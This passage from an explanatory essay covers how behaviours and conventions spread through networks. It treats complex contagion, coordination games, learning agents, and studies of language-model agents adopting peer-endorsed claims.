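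The need for different sources changes which networks spread a behaviour best. Suppose each agent in the ring of a thousand is now linked to the two nearest agents on either side and adopts the behaviour only after two of its contacts have. If two adjacent agents adopt it, the next agent on either side has both as contacts and adopts it too, so the behaviour still spreads to two more agents per round.

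In a simple contagion, one link to the far side of the ring would start a second wave there. In the complex case, the agent at the other end sees only one adopter and does not adopt. A new wave needs three long links. Two must lead to the same agent, and the third to one of that agent's contacts, which then also sees two adopters. Centola and Macy note that even on a ring of 16 agents, three randomly placed links have almost no chance of forming this pattern.

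Long links can also hinder the spread if they replace local ones. When each agent has four contacts, the local connection between one stretch of the ring and the next needs all its links, so removing one stops the spread at that point. When each agent has ten contacts, the corresponding connection has fifteen links and needs only three, so replacing some with long links can speed up the spread. Replacing too many stops a complex contagion altogether, whereas a simple one continues as long as the network stays connected.

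Centola and Macy's ring is an extreme case of a clustered network, where an agent's contacts tend to be each other's contacts. But clustering doesn't help every behaviour with a threshold. According to the review *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), clustering makes cascades in Watts's model smaller when agents have very few or very many contacts, and larger in between.

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested the idea on 1,528 people who had joined an online health community. He gave each person a place in a network and six or eight anonymous "health buddies". The behaviour was registering for a health forum that nobody outside the experiment could see. Whenever someone registered, their buddies got an email inviting them to do the same. Centola ran six trials, each comparing a clustered network with a random one in which everyone had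 the same number of buddies.

On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random networks. The behaviour also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second message than after only one. A third message had a smaller additional effect, and further messages had no significant effect, though few people received that many.

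Because Centola controlled the networks, differences between the kinds of people who become friends can't explain the result. But each trial began with a single seed, so some people must have registered after one message, or nothing could have spread. The networks were also small, with 98 to 144 members, so long links could shorten the paths between people only slightly.

### When a single example sometimes works

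These early adoptions matter more in a large population. On a random network where everyone has ten contacts, an early adopter has nine contacts left to convert, and hardly any of them know another adopter. If a single example persuades a contact 15% of the time, each adopter converts 1.35 others on average and the behaviour grows exponentially, even if a second example would be far more persuasive. At 5%, each adopter converts only 0.45 others, so spread from a single seed stalls unless clustering supplies second and third examples.

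*How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?* also concludes that even a low chance of adoption after one contact can start exponential growth and favour random networks. The outcome also depends on how long agents stay engaged, since some switch back or stop passing the behaviour on. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), adding a little noise to the threshold rule reverses the advantage of clustering. The paper advises anyone who wants a behaviour to spread to create long links rather than links between people who already share a contact.

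Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, varied both the basic chance of adoption and the effect of reinforcement. Clustered networks spread behaviours better when agents almost never adopt without reinforcement and almost always adopt with it. Many behaviours probably don't meet these conditions, so a designer who knows only that agents respond to repeated examples can't tell whether clustering would speed up or slow down a behaviour's spread.

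Growth curves also can't be used to tell whether a behaviour spreads through reinforcement. In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) define reinforcement as a higher chance of adoption than independent influences would produce. If one adopting friend has a 10% chance of converting a person, two friends acting independently have a 19% chance, so only a figure above 19% counts as reinforcement. In their simulations with realistic settings, behaviours with reinforcement still grow exponentially and look much like simple contagions.

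All of these models assume that agents can see what their contacts are doing. An agent that learns only from its own experience sees only what the partners it has met did. Suppose such an agent shows a behaviour whenever at least two of its last five partners did, a threshold of 40%. If every agent could see the whole population, the tipping point would also be 40%. With random partners and a memory of five, it falls to about 13%, because some agents happen to meet two adopters even when adopters are scarce. At 20% adoption, about 26% of agents have met enough adopters to show the behaviour themselves.

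A behaviour with a single seed still doesn't spread under this rule if partners are random. At 1% adoption, only about one agent in a thousand has met two adopters in its last five meetings. But if agents keep meeting the same few partners and don't track who is who, one persistent adopter can supply both examples, and the behaviour spreads like a simple contagion.

### Language model agents and their peers

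In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured the thresholds of language model agents. They told a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that it was a reasonable person who weighs what peers think. Then they showed it a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and said how many of its ten peers had already accepted it. The other peers had not given an opinion. The agent had to answer with one word, to either adopt or decline the forecast.

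Before a language model produces the next piece of text, it computes a score for each possible piece. Banerjee and Moghaddas took the scores for the beginnings of the two answers and converted their difference into a probability of adoption. They did this for each number of endorsing peers from zero to ten.

The resulting curve is S-shaped: the probability stays low for the first few peers, rises steeply, and levels off. If each peer had an independent chance of convincing the agent, the first peer would add the most and each later one less. Banerjee and Moghaddas define the threshold as the number of peers at which the probability reaches 50%, and they found several things that shift it:

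- **Plausibility.** Less plausible forecasts need more endorsements. In a second model, Mistral-7B, the threshold was 2.1 peers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.
- **Source.** A plausible forecast needed three endorsements if the peers were professional meteorologists, but 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumours.
- **Character.** Agents with instructions to be trusting and socially attuned adopted even implausible claims after one endorsement. Agents with instructions to be sceptical never adopted, even when all ten peers had.
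- **Earlier beliefs.** The threshold for 22°C rose substantially if the prompt mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap.

Adding up the separate effects of forecast, source and character accounted for 92% of the variation in thresholds across 27 combinations of the three. Banerjee and Moghaddas interpret this as reflecting a single underlying quantity, how well a claim fits what the agent already believes. Part of the S-shape may come from the standard prompt, which gave the agent a threshold rule by telling it that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do. The curve therefore shows how an agent with these instructions behaves, and a model without them might respond differently.

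They then placed 30 agents in networks where each had six contacts on average. About 12% of agents believed the claim at the start. In each step, every undecided agent received the share of its contacts that believed the claim, expressed as a number out of ten peers, and adopted the claim with the probability the model gave. The forecast was 36°C, a borderline case in which the claim could either spread or fail.

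After 15 steps, an average of 67% of agents believed the claim in the clustered networks, against 43% in the random ones. Individual runs varied widely. If we pick one of the 100 runs on clustered networks and one of the 100 on random networks, the claim has spread further in the clustered network about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference was smaller with Mistral (83% against 65%) and with claims about commuting times (62% against 48%). This fits the condition Wan and colleagues identified, because these agents almost never adopted a claim without reinforcement and were very likely to adopt it with enough reinforcement.

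On networks with a few very well-connected agents, the same borderline claim sometimes reached nearly everyone and sometimes hardly anyone under identical conditions. Hardly any single run came close to the average, as is also true of outbreaks of a simple contagion.

### After the support is gone

A belief that needs several supporters to spread may survive with fewer. To test this, Banerjee and Moghaddas let agents drop a belief as well as adopt it. They asked agents that already held the belief whether to maintain or abandon it, given how many of their peers still held it. They also raised the share of permanent believers step by step from zero to 40%, then lowered it again.

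As the share of permanent believers rose, the other agents adopted the claim only once that share was substantial. When the permanent believers were then turned into ordinary agents, everyone kept believing the claim, even after no permanent believers remained. The gap between the share needed to establish a claim and the share needed to maintain it was larger for less plausible claims. An implausible claim was hard to establish, but once everyone believed it, it was about as secure as a plausible one.

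Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment shows that removing the original source of a behaviour may come too late, because the other agents now support each other. When they let the permanent believers change their minds, every agent still saw that all its peers believed the claim, so nothing prompted it to reconsider. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude more broadly that a false consensus is much harder to remove than to prevent, but the experiment doesn't show how many dissenters, or how much contrary evidence, would break the consensus.

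The population had only 30 agents, whereas experiments on copied cheating have used networks of 256. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The claims were predictions that the agents couldn't check, so the results may not carry over to moral claims, or to factual ones, where a model can draw on what it knows. Only one claim circulated at a time, so claims never competed. Agents also had nothing to lose by accepting a forecast, whereas an agent that copies an action may lose a reward.

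### Artificial agents among people

In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) compared the thresholds of language models with those of people. They used two earlier experiments in which participants chose between energy policies or messaging apps, or rejected all the options. Each option came with a list of features and the percentage of peers who supported it or friends who used it. The researchers gave the same kinds of choices to five language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They described the age, education and income of particular participants and asked the models to answer as those people.

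From the choices, Feng and colleagues estimated how much each agent valued the features of an option, the status quo, and the support of others. The threshold is then

(value of the status quo − value of the option's features) / weight given to others' support

An agent with a threshold of zero or less adopts without persuasion, and one with a threshold of 1 or more never adopts. All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments. In the choice of policies, peer support accounted for 13% of the total importance that people gave to all attributes, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5 and about 30% for Claude. GPT-5 mini was an exception at 12%, but its threshold was still lower than the human one.

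Feng and colleagues then simulated spread on 18 friendship networks from American schools, with 25 to 1,877 students each. They drew the thresholds from the experiments and started with 1% of members as adopters. When GPT-3.5 agents replaced 20% of the members, policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network, and apps gained 2.22 times as many users. Artificial agents adopt after fewer examples and then serve as examples themselves, so people with higher thresholds follow. In Granovetter's terms, the agents fill gaps at the low end of the threshold distribution.

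The choices came from real people and real models, but the spread took place only in a simulation. Nobody in it knew which contacts were artificial, and people who did know might give those contacts less or more weight. The networks also stayed fixed, while real people can drop or add contacts. The multipliers apply to GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the comparison. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, since all five models raised adoption in both settings and their thresholds stayed below the human level when the researchers changed the wording and format of the prompts.

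## When a new convention displaces an old one

So far, thresholds have been properties of the agents, such as how many people must already be rioting before a person joins in. In a coordination game, where the players do best by choosing the same action, the threshold follows from the payoffs. Suppose a population follows an old convention, A, and a few agents start playing a new one, B. Two agents that both play A get 2 each, two that both play B get 3 each, and two that play different actions get nothing.

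If a share x of an agent's partners play B, the agent earns 3x per meeting on average by playing B and 2(1 − x) by playing A. B is the better reply when 3x > 2(1 − x), which simplifies to

x > 2/5

The adoption threshold is therefore 40%. If all agents meet each other equally often, 40% is also the tipping point for the whole population. A single B player among a thousand agents earns nothing, although all of them would be better off if they switched to B together.

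The threshold also depends on the payoff from a mismatch. Suppose A is a safe choice that gives 2 whatever the partner does, while B still gives 3 if the partner plays B and nothing otherwise. An agent then compares an expected payoff of 3x from B with a certain 2 from A, so the threshold rises to 2/3. Economists call an action risk-dominant if it is the better reply for an agent whose partners are equally likely to play either action, which means its threshold is below 1/2. B is risk-dominant in the original game, but A is risk-dominant when it is the safe choice, even though a population that plays B gets a higher payoff in both games.

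These calculations assume that an agent uses the same action with all its partners, knows the payoffs, and chooses the best reply to its partners' current actions. An agent that has to learn the payoffs by trial and error faces a further obstacle, because its first attempts at B mostly yield no payoff.

### On a ring and on a grid

Suppose the thousand agents in the ring play only with their two neighbours and reconsider their actions one at a time in random order. An agent next to a B player sees at least 50% of its neighbours playing B, which is above the threshold, so it switches to B. Two adjacent B players don't switch back, for the same reason. B therefore advances at constant speed and takes over the ring in about 500 rounds, as a simple contagion would. A single B player, however, has no B neighbours, so it goes back to A if it reconsiders before either neighbour does, which happens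 one time in three.

On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, an agent beside a flat front has one B neighbour in four. That 25% is too few to make it switch from A. The B players at the front don't gain by going back to A, since even those at the corners of a block have two B neighbours. A ten-by-ten block therefore stays at 100 agents as long as everyone plays the best reply. A ragged group can still fill its gaps, because an agent in a notch has two B neighbours. Montanari and Saberi point out in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* that a finite group on such a grid can't spread beyond the smallest rectangle that encloses it.

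Adding neighbours can restart the spread. If agents also play with their diagonal neighbours, an agent beside a flat front has three Bs among its eight neighbours, or 37.5%, which is still slightly too few. If they play with everyone up to two steps away in each direction, it has ten among twenty-four, or about 42%, and a large enough block of B players grows. The extra contacts on the grid reach deeper into the block as well as away from it, so the share of Bs among the neighbours of an agent at the front approaches one half as the neighbourhood expands. In Watts's random networks, extra contacts instead made cascades harder.

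### Why the limit is one half

Morris's *Contagion* (2000) analyses how far a new action can spread through any network by best replies alone. It assumes an infinite population in which each agent has a limited number of contacts. A network's contagion threshold is the highest adoption threshold at which some finite group of B players can still convert everyone. The table lists the contagion threshold for several networks and the payoff B needs to spread if A yields 2 and a mismatch yields 0.

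| Network | Contagion threshold | B spreads if it pays more than |
|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours | 1/2 | 2 |
| Grid, 24 neighbours | 5/12 | 2.80 |
| Grid, 8 neighbours | 3/8 | 3.33 |
| Hierarchy, two subordinates each | 1/3 | 4 |
| Grid, 4 neighbours | 1/4 | 6 |
| Row of three-agent teams | 1/4 | 6 |

In the last network, each agent plays with its two teammates and with one member of the team on either side. Even if an entire neighbouring team has switched to B, only one of the agent's four partners has.

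Morris proved that no network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. The proof counts the links between A players and B players. Suppose agents switch from A to B only if more than half of their contacts play B. When an agent switches, its links to B players leave the count and its links to A players enter it. More links leave than enter, so every switch lowers the count. A finite group of B players starts with a finite count, which can't fall below zero, so the spread must end. On the four-neighbour grid, an agent needs at least three B neighbours to switch, so each switch lowers the count by at least two. A group with 40 links to A players can therefore convert at most 20 more agents.

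A convention that is not risk-dominant thus can't spread from a small group through best replies on any network, however large its advantage once everyone has adopted it. With a threshold of 2/5, the outcome depends on the network. B is stopped by cohesive groups, whose members have most of their contacts within the group. If each member of a group of A players has more than 60% of its contacts within the group, none of them will ever have enough B contacts to switch. On the four-neighbour grid, the agents on one side of a straight line form such a group, because each has at least 75% of its contacts on its own side. Morris also showed that the two conventions can coexist indefinitely on networks like these.

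B can spread exponentially if one B contact is enough to convert an agent. In the hierarchy, each agent has three contacts, so one B contact is a third of the total. If B's payoff were 5, the threshold would be 2/7, so every new adopter would convert both its subordinates and the number of new adopters would double at each level. With a payoff of 3, one B contact converts only agents that have one or two contacts. After one contact converts a two-contact agent, that agent has only one other contact left to convert, so the reproduction number on a random network can't exceed 1. At these payoffs, a single seed can't start exponential growth there, however many contacts the other agents have.

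The stall on the grid also depends on how the first B players are placed. Lee and Valentinyi proved in *Interactive contagion* that if every agent has some fixed probability, however small, of starting with B, a large enough population with nearest-neighbour contacts almost certainly ends up with the risk-dominant action. A square of four B players can survive on its own because each has two B neighbours. If two surviving blocks are one agent apart, the agents in the gap have a B on each side and switch to B, which joins the blocks.

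### Which convention lasts

If everyone already plays A, best replies alone can't move the population away from it. In 1993 two papers added occasional mistakes. In Young's model, players choose the best reply to a sample of past games but sometimes pick another action. Bokrantz, in an essay on that model, explains that such mistakes prevent the population from settling permanently, so Young asked where it spends its time as mistakes become very rare. The states that still occupy a positive share of the time in that limit are called stochastically stable, and Young proved that in his model they are all conventions. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) let actions become more or less common according to their current success, with mistakes in every period. In two-action games like this one, both approaches select the risk-dominant convention.

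This happens because leaving A takes fewer mistakes than leaving B. Suppose a thousand agents all meet each other. To leave A, about 400 of them must play B by mistake at the same time, which makes B the better reply for the rest. To leave B, about 600 must play A by mistake at the same time. If mistakes become ten times rarer, the chance of 400 at once falls by a factor of 10^400 and the chance of 600 at once by a factor of 10^600. When mistakes are rare enough, the population leaves B far less often than A, so it spends almost all its time with B.

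In the game where A is safe, these numbers are about 667 to leave A and 333 to leave B, so A lasts even though everyone would earn more with B. Long-run selection therefore favours the convention that is harder to upset, which can be the worse one. If skipping a safety check always earns a small reward, and carrying it out earns a larger one only when the partner does too, mistakes alone may lead a population back to skipping.

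"In the long run" can mean an extremely long time. Suppose every agent meets every other, and in each round each agent has a 5% chance of playing the wrong action. The binomial distribution gives the average wait until enough agents play B by mistake in the same round:

| Agents | Mistakes needed at once | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | about 970 rounds |
| 20 | 8 | about 350,000 rounds |
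| 40 | 16 | about 33 billion rounds |

The wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. In the earlier SIS example, where the number of adopters grew exponentially, a population a thousand times larger added only about 23 rounds. Here, going from 20 agents to 40 multiplies the wait by more than 90,000. Adoption stays close to the mistake rate until enough mistakes coincide, and then the rest of the population follows within a few rounds. A committed minority that always plays B can shorten the wait, because fewer mistakes then have to coincide.

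### How neighbours shorten the wait

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that when a large population mixes uniformly, history largely determines which convention it follows over any realistic period. When agents interact with small sets of neighbours, mistakes are more likely to decide the outcome.

On the ring, B can start spreading from just two adjacent agents. If each of the thousand agents makes a mistake once in a thousand rounds, two neighbours make one in the same round about once in a thousand rounds, and B then needs about 500 more rounds to spread around the ring. If everyone met everyone, B would need 400 mistakes in the same round, and the chance of that in any one round would be about one in 10^910. A larger ring offers more places for B to start, so B doesn't take longer to get started. New B groups appear at a steady rate and each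 widens at a steady speed, so early adoption grows roughly with the square of time. The change is also hard to reverse, because if two adjacent agents switch to A in a population that plays B, one of each agent's two neighbours still plays B, which is enough to bring both agents back to B.

B can become common without spreading from one group to another. As Morris notes, Young later showed that change can be fast if every agent belongs to a small, close-knit group, because each group can switch by itself. In the row of three-agent teams, B can't pass from team to team, but once all three members of a team play B, each keeps playing it because two of its four contacts do too. Mistakes can switch many teams to B at the same time, so a population of a million teams takes no longer to reach a given share of B than a population of a thousand.

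Mistakes also let the stalled block on the grid grow again. If an agent beside a flat side plays B by mistake, the agents next to it along that side see two Bs and switch, and the switching continues until a new row has formed. Removing a row of ten takes nine mistakes in quick succession, because the agents at its ends still see two Bs among their four neighbours each time another drops out. A longer side has more places where a mistake can start a new row, and a longer row takes more mistakes to remove. Large blocks therefore tend to grow and small ones tend to disappear.

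Montanari and Saberi turned this into a general way to compare networks. They imagined converting agents from A to B one at a time, in the easiest order, and scored each stage by counting the links between A and B players and subtracting a credit for each B player. The credit increases with B's payoff advantage. When mistakes are rare, the wait for B to take over grows exponentially with the highest score reached along the way, so that maximum measures the barrier to switching.

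For payoffs of 2, 3 and 0 on the four-neighbour grid, the credit is 0.8 per B player. Converting an agent that sees one B raises the score by 1.2, and converting one that sees two lowers it by 0.8, which agrees with the 40% threshold. A square block with L agents on each side has 4L links to A players, so its score is

4L − 0.8L²

The score is 3.2 for a single agent, 4.8 for a two-by-two or three-by-three block, 3.2 for a four-by-four block and zero for a five-by-five block. Shapes between these squares have slightly higher scores, but the barrier still lies at fewer than a dozen agents, even in a population of a billion.

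A random network in which each agent also has four contacts has few short loops, so a small connected group of s agents typically has 2s + 2 links to outsiders. Subtracting the credit gives a score of 1.2s + 2, which rises with every agent that joins and begins to fall only when the group is a substantial part of the population. The barrier is therefore proportional to the number of agents, and the wait grows exponentially with that number. Both networks have the same number of agents and links, so the wait depends on whether a group of B players can grow while most of its contacts stay inside it.

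Long links have the same effect if there are enough of them. Montanari and Saberi studied grids on which every agent also has some distant contacts. If the chance of a link falls more slowly than the inverse square of the distance, the wait can again grow exponentially with the population. If it falls faster, B spreads much as on an ordinary grid, but small, densely linked groups are slow to switch near the end.

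Leaving an established convention is a different problem from settling into any stable arrangement when agents start with a mixture of actions. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* found that settling takes longer when the average path between two agents is longer. A ring, which has long paths, can therefore be slow to settle from a mixed start but still abandon a universal convention faster than a random network does.

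### When change is fast on every network

Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, found conditions under which the network no longer decides between a short wait and an endless one. They used the logit rule, under which mistakes are rarer the more they cost. For the payoffs 2, 3 and 0, an agent that sees a share x of Bs among its contacts plays B with probability

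1 / (1 + e^(β(1 − 2.5x)))

where β expresses how reliably agents choose the better action. If β is 2.94, an agent that sees no Bs plays B 5% of the time. With 20% of Bs among its contacts, the figure is 19%, with 40% it is 50%, and with all of them it is 99%.

These mistakes also change the tipping point. In a very large population where everyone meets everyone, adoption stays constant on average when the formula's output equals the share put into it. With β at 2.94, this happens at about 10%, 25% and 99%. If everyone starts with A, mistakes and the agents that respond to them raise adoption to 10%, where it stops. The tipping point has fallen from 40% to 25%, but in a large population adoption still has to rise from 10% to 25% by chance.

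If B's payoff is high enough, the two lower levels disappear and adoption tends to rise to the highest. Kreindler and Young proved that this happens on every network without isolated agents if agents that see no Bs play B at least 5% of the time and B's payoff is over 83% higher than A's. The expected time until half the population plays B then has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the population's size, though if agents have unequal numbers of contacts, well-connected agents count for more towards that half. If A's payoff is 2, B's has to be more than 3.66, so the proof doesn't cover a payoff of 3. At a payoff of 5, agents reconsider fewer than 80 times each on average before B reaches half, and at 6 no more than 55 times. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* extends such limits to networks with one-way influence and to several new conventions that compete with each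 other.

On a random network with four contacts per agent, this result is compatible with the exponential wait that Montanari and Saberi found, because the two assume different rates of mistakes. Suppose B's payoff is 4, twice A's. An agent then needs more than a third of its contacts to play B before it prefers B, so one in four isn't enough, and the wait grows exponentially with the population as mistakes become rare. With mistakes at 5%, Kreindler and Young's theorem guarantees a short wait, because the mistakes supply a steady stream of B players. If B's payoff were more than 6, one B contact in four would be enough, and the wait would be short even with rare mistakes.

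The two models differ in other ways that work in the same direction. Montanari and Saberi measured the time until every agent plays B, whereas Kreindler and Young measured the time until half do. Montanari and Saberi's logit rule also adds up payoffs over all contacts, so well-connected agents make fewer mistakes, while in Kreindler and Young's model only the share of contacts playing each convention matters. To predict how long a population of artificial agents will keep an old convention, a designer therefore needs to know how often the agents deviate, how much higher the alternative's payoff is, and who interacts with whom.

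Experiments with people cast some doubt on the best-reply rule. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people played a Stag Hunt, a coordination game in which one action is safe and the other is risky but pays more if both players choose it. Some played on a clustered network, made up of tightly linked groups, and others on a random one. Simulations had predicted that the clustered networks would reach the better outcome more often, but they didn't. The players were not simply choosing the best reply to their neighbours' last moves, and simulations that used the players' actual rule matched the results. The advantage of clustered networks in these models may therefore not carry over to agents that choose in some other way.

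## Agents that learn only from their own payoffs

An agent can choose the best reply only if it knows the payoffs and can see what its partners are doing. Many learning agents have only a record of their own actions and the payoffs they received. A new convention can still spread to them, because each partner that adopts it changes the payoffs these agents get from their own actions.

A common kind of reinforcement learner keeps an estimate of what each action is worth. In every round it chooses an action, usually the one with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. It then receives a payoff and moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards it:

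new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a payoff of 0 lowers an estimate of 1.9 to 1.71 and leaves the estimate for the other action unchanged. This update rule is a simple form of Q-learning, named after the symbol Q for the estimates.

Suppose such agents play the earlier game, in which a match on A pays 2, a match on B pays 3 and a mismatch pays nothing. Everyone follows the convention of playing A but chooses at random between the two actions in 10% of rounds, so each agent plays B in 5% of rounds. Each agent's estimated payoff settles near 2 × 0.95, or 1.9, for A and near 3 × 0.05, or 0.15, for B. B becomes the better choice only when it makes up more than 40% of play, so the convention of playing A persists. Exploration alone would push B past that level only if agents chose at random more than 80% of the time.

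An old convention is harder to displace when agents explore at a fixed rate than when they follow the logit rule. Under the logit rule, agents played B more often as its prospects improved, which lowered the tipping point to 25%. Agents that explore at a fixed rate try a slightly worse action no more often than a much worse one. At 10% exploration, about 39% of them must rate B above A before the rest follow.

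Luck can mislead a single agent into preferring B. With α = 0.1 and A's estimate at 1.9, B's estimate would overtake A's after ten attempts in a row in which the partner also happened to play B, a chance of about one in ten trillion. With α = 0.5, two such attempts are enough, and the chance is one in 400. But the next failed attempt at B halves its estimate from about 2.3 to 1.1, and the agent returns to A.

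### When a partner switches

Suppose an agent always meets the same partner, and that partner changes to B for good, apart from occasional exploration. Playing A now earns the agent 0.1 on average instead of 1.9. After about 34 plays, the agent's estimate for A has fallen below 0.15, so it switches to B even if it hasn't tried B in the meantime. If one attempt at B has succeeded, it switches after about 16 plays.

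If the agent has four partners and two of them switch to B, the agent earns an average of 1 from playing A and 1.5 from playing B. A best-reply agent would switch at once. The learner tries B about once every 20 rounds and needs about ten tries before its estimate of B's payoff passes 1. This takes about 200 rounds if payoffs stay close to their averages. Random swings in the estimates usually shorten the wait, and an agent that explores twice as often needs about half as long.

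When a thousand agents mix at random, one agent switching from A to B raises the average payoff the others get from B by only about 0.003 and lowers the average they get from A by about 0.002. A behaviour therefore spreads most easily between agents that meet often.

Chance switches between conventions also become rarer. A group of ten best-reply agents abandons A once four of them happen to play B in the same round. Value learners would hardly react to such a round, because it can raise the estimate of B only for the agents that played B, and with α = 0.1 it moves their estimates only a tenth of the way to the payoff.

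### The highest-cumulative-reward rule

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, asked whether agents with so little information can agree on a convention at all. Their example is a factory whose robots have worked for five years when new parts arrive. The robots can assemble the parts with either of two widgets, but two robots that use different widgets incur a high cost. The widgets didn't exist when the designer built the robots, so the designer couldn't tell them which one to use and could only give them a general rule for learning from payoffs.

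Shoham and Tennenholtz studied a rule called highest cumulative reward. An agent adds up what each action has earned over a certain past period and switches only if the other action's total is higher. It doesn't explore. In the main game, each player gets 1 if their actions match and −1 if they don't.

In this game, an agent can work out from its payoff what its partner did. If it played A and lost 1, the partner played B. The agent's total for A is therefore the number of A players it met while playing A, minus the number of B players. Its total for B is the number of B players it met while playing B, minus the number of A players. B's total is higher exactly when the agent has met more B players than A players overall. An agent that looks only at its own payoffs therefore follows the majority of its partners.

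Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, given enough meetings, a population using this rule reaches a convention with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and then never leaves it. The proof requires that the two conventions have equal payoffs if both are positive, and that a mismatch gives at least one player a negative payoff. The game with payoffs of 2, 3 and 0 fails both conditions.

With those payoffs, no agent would ever change its action, because the total for its current action can't fall below zero and the total for an action it has never tried is zero. A thousand agents that started evenly divided would stay that way, however often they failed to coordinate. Subtracting 1 from every payoff leaves the best replies unchanged but lets agents change actions, because failures to coordinate then push a total below zero. The size of the rewards can therefore determine whether a convention forms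 at all. In *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations*, reinforcement learners also develop conventions for resolving conflicts, and the payoffs affect how stable and efficient those conventions are.

The theorem also covers a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent always gets a higher payoff by defecting, but both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Agents that use the rule eventually all cooperate. In simulations this took so long that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered the rule useless for most practical purposes in this game. In the coordination game, however, the rule came close to the fastest possible speed.

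Agents have to take part in meetings to learn anything, so establishing a convention among n agents with any rule based on an agent's own history takes a number of meetings that grows at least as fast as n log n. With a thousand agents, it takes about 3,700 random meetings until every agent has had at least one.

### Agreement on networks

In *Emergence of social conventions in complex networks*, Delgado (2002) measured how many meetings it took for 90% of agents to choose the same action. The agents used the highest-cumulative-reward rule with a memory of one past play, and each started with a random action. Delgado compared four networks: a ring where agents meet only nearby agents, a small-world network made by rewiring some of a ring's links at random, a scale-free network with a few very well-connected agents, and a complete network where everyone can meet everyone. The first three had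 the same average number of contacts per agent.

With N agents, the number of meetings grew roughly as N³ on the ring and roughly as N log N on the other three networks. Doubling the population therefore quadruples the meetings per agent on the ring but hardly changes them on the other networks. Delgado averaged 25 runs for each population size, with up to 50,000 agents on the scale-free and complete networks but no more than 1,000 on the ring.

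In the earlier ring example, B advanced at constant speed because it had the higher payoff. Here the two conventions pay the same, so the boundary between a stretch of A players and a stretch of B players presumably drifts back and forth at random. Drifting a distance proportional to N takes on the order of N² steps. The boundary can move only when agents next to it meet, which happens about once in N meetings, so the total number of meetings grows as N³. Delgado links the difference to the greatest distance between two agents in each network, but does not determine the exact relation.

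Delgado also tested agents that see what all their neighbours are doing and usually follow the majority. On the ring, the number of updates they needed also grew with the cube of N. On the other networks it grew in proportion to N, compared with N log N for agents that learn only from their own payoffs. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 agents on those networks therefore raises the meetings needed per payoff learner by a factor of about 1.6, while the updates needed per observer stay roughly constant. In these simulations, the network mattered far more than whether agents could observe each other.

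### Learning from private meetings

In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau studied agents that learn while playing against a different partner each time. Only the two agents in an interaction see what happens in it. Each agent has to find a policy that works against a changing series of partners who are also learning, whereas in the usual two-player setting it can adapt to one opponent's habits.

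In *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) placed 225 agents that learn only from their own payoffs on a 15-by-15 grid. Each player received 4 if their actions matched and −1 if they didn't. The researchers counted a norm as established once the average payoff reached 3.5. Agents that explore 10% of the time can't average more than 3.525, so for them this threshold required almost complete agreement.

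The time depended heavily on how the agents learned. Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.1 and 10% exploration needed about 100 rounds. Agents that adjusted their probabilities of choosing each action, with larger steps when they were doing badly, needed about 1,000. Agents that kept a tally of their partners' past actions and played the best reply to it needed about 50,000, and they could see what their current partner did, while the Q-learners used only the payoff.

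Agents that met only their four nearest neighbours agreed on a norm faster than agents with larger neighbourhoods, because they met the same few partners often. This outweighed the delay that Mukherjee and colleagues had expected if different norms formed in different places.

Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir (2009), in *Topology and memory effect on convention emergence*, found the opposite on ring-like networks, where agreement came faster as neighbourhoods grew, until each covered about 30% of the population. The distance between agents may explain the difference. On a small grid whose edges join up, no two of the 225 agents are more than 14 steps apart, while in a ring of 100 agents with two neighbours each, some are 50 steps apart. Small neighbourhoods help nearby agents agree quickly, but distant groups then take longer to agree with each other.

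### Sub-conventions

Different groups in a population can also settle permanently on different conventions. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, report that Sen and Airiau had seen two populations that rarely met develop different norms. A group that follows A can keep doing so as long as few of its meetings are with B players. For example, if two agents each get 2 when both play A, 3 when both play B and 0 when they differ, and agents choose at random 10% of the time, A stays the better choice in its group if fewer than about 39% of its members' meetings are with the other group.

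Villatoro and colleagues found sub-conventions within a single connected population of 100 Q-learners with an exploration rate of 25%. When two agents met, the majority action was the one more common in their combined memories of past actions, with ties settled at random. An agent that chose the majority action earned a reward equal to its own share of those majority actions, and an agent that chose the other action earned nothing.

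In networks with hubs, lasting sub-conventions formed when both agents learned from every meeting. For example, two hubs may be linked, each with three other contacts that meet only that hub. If one hub and its contacts always choose A, and the other hub and its contacts always choose B, the outer contacts have no reason to change because their only partner agrees with them. Each hub meets agents that agree with it in three-quarters of its meetings.

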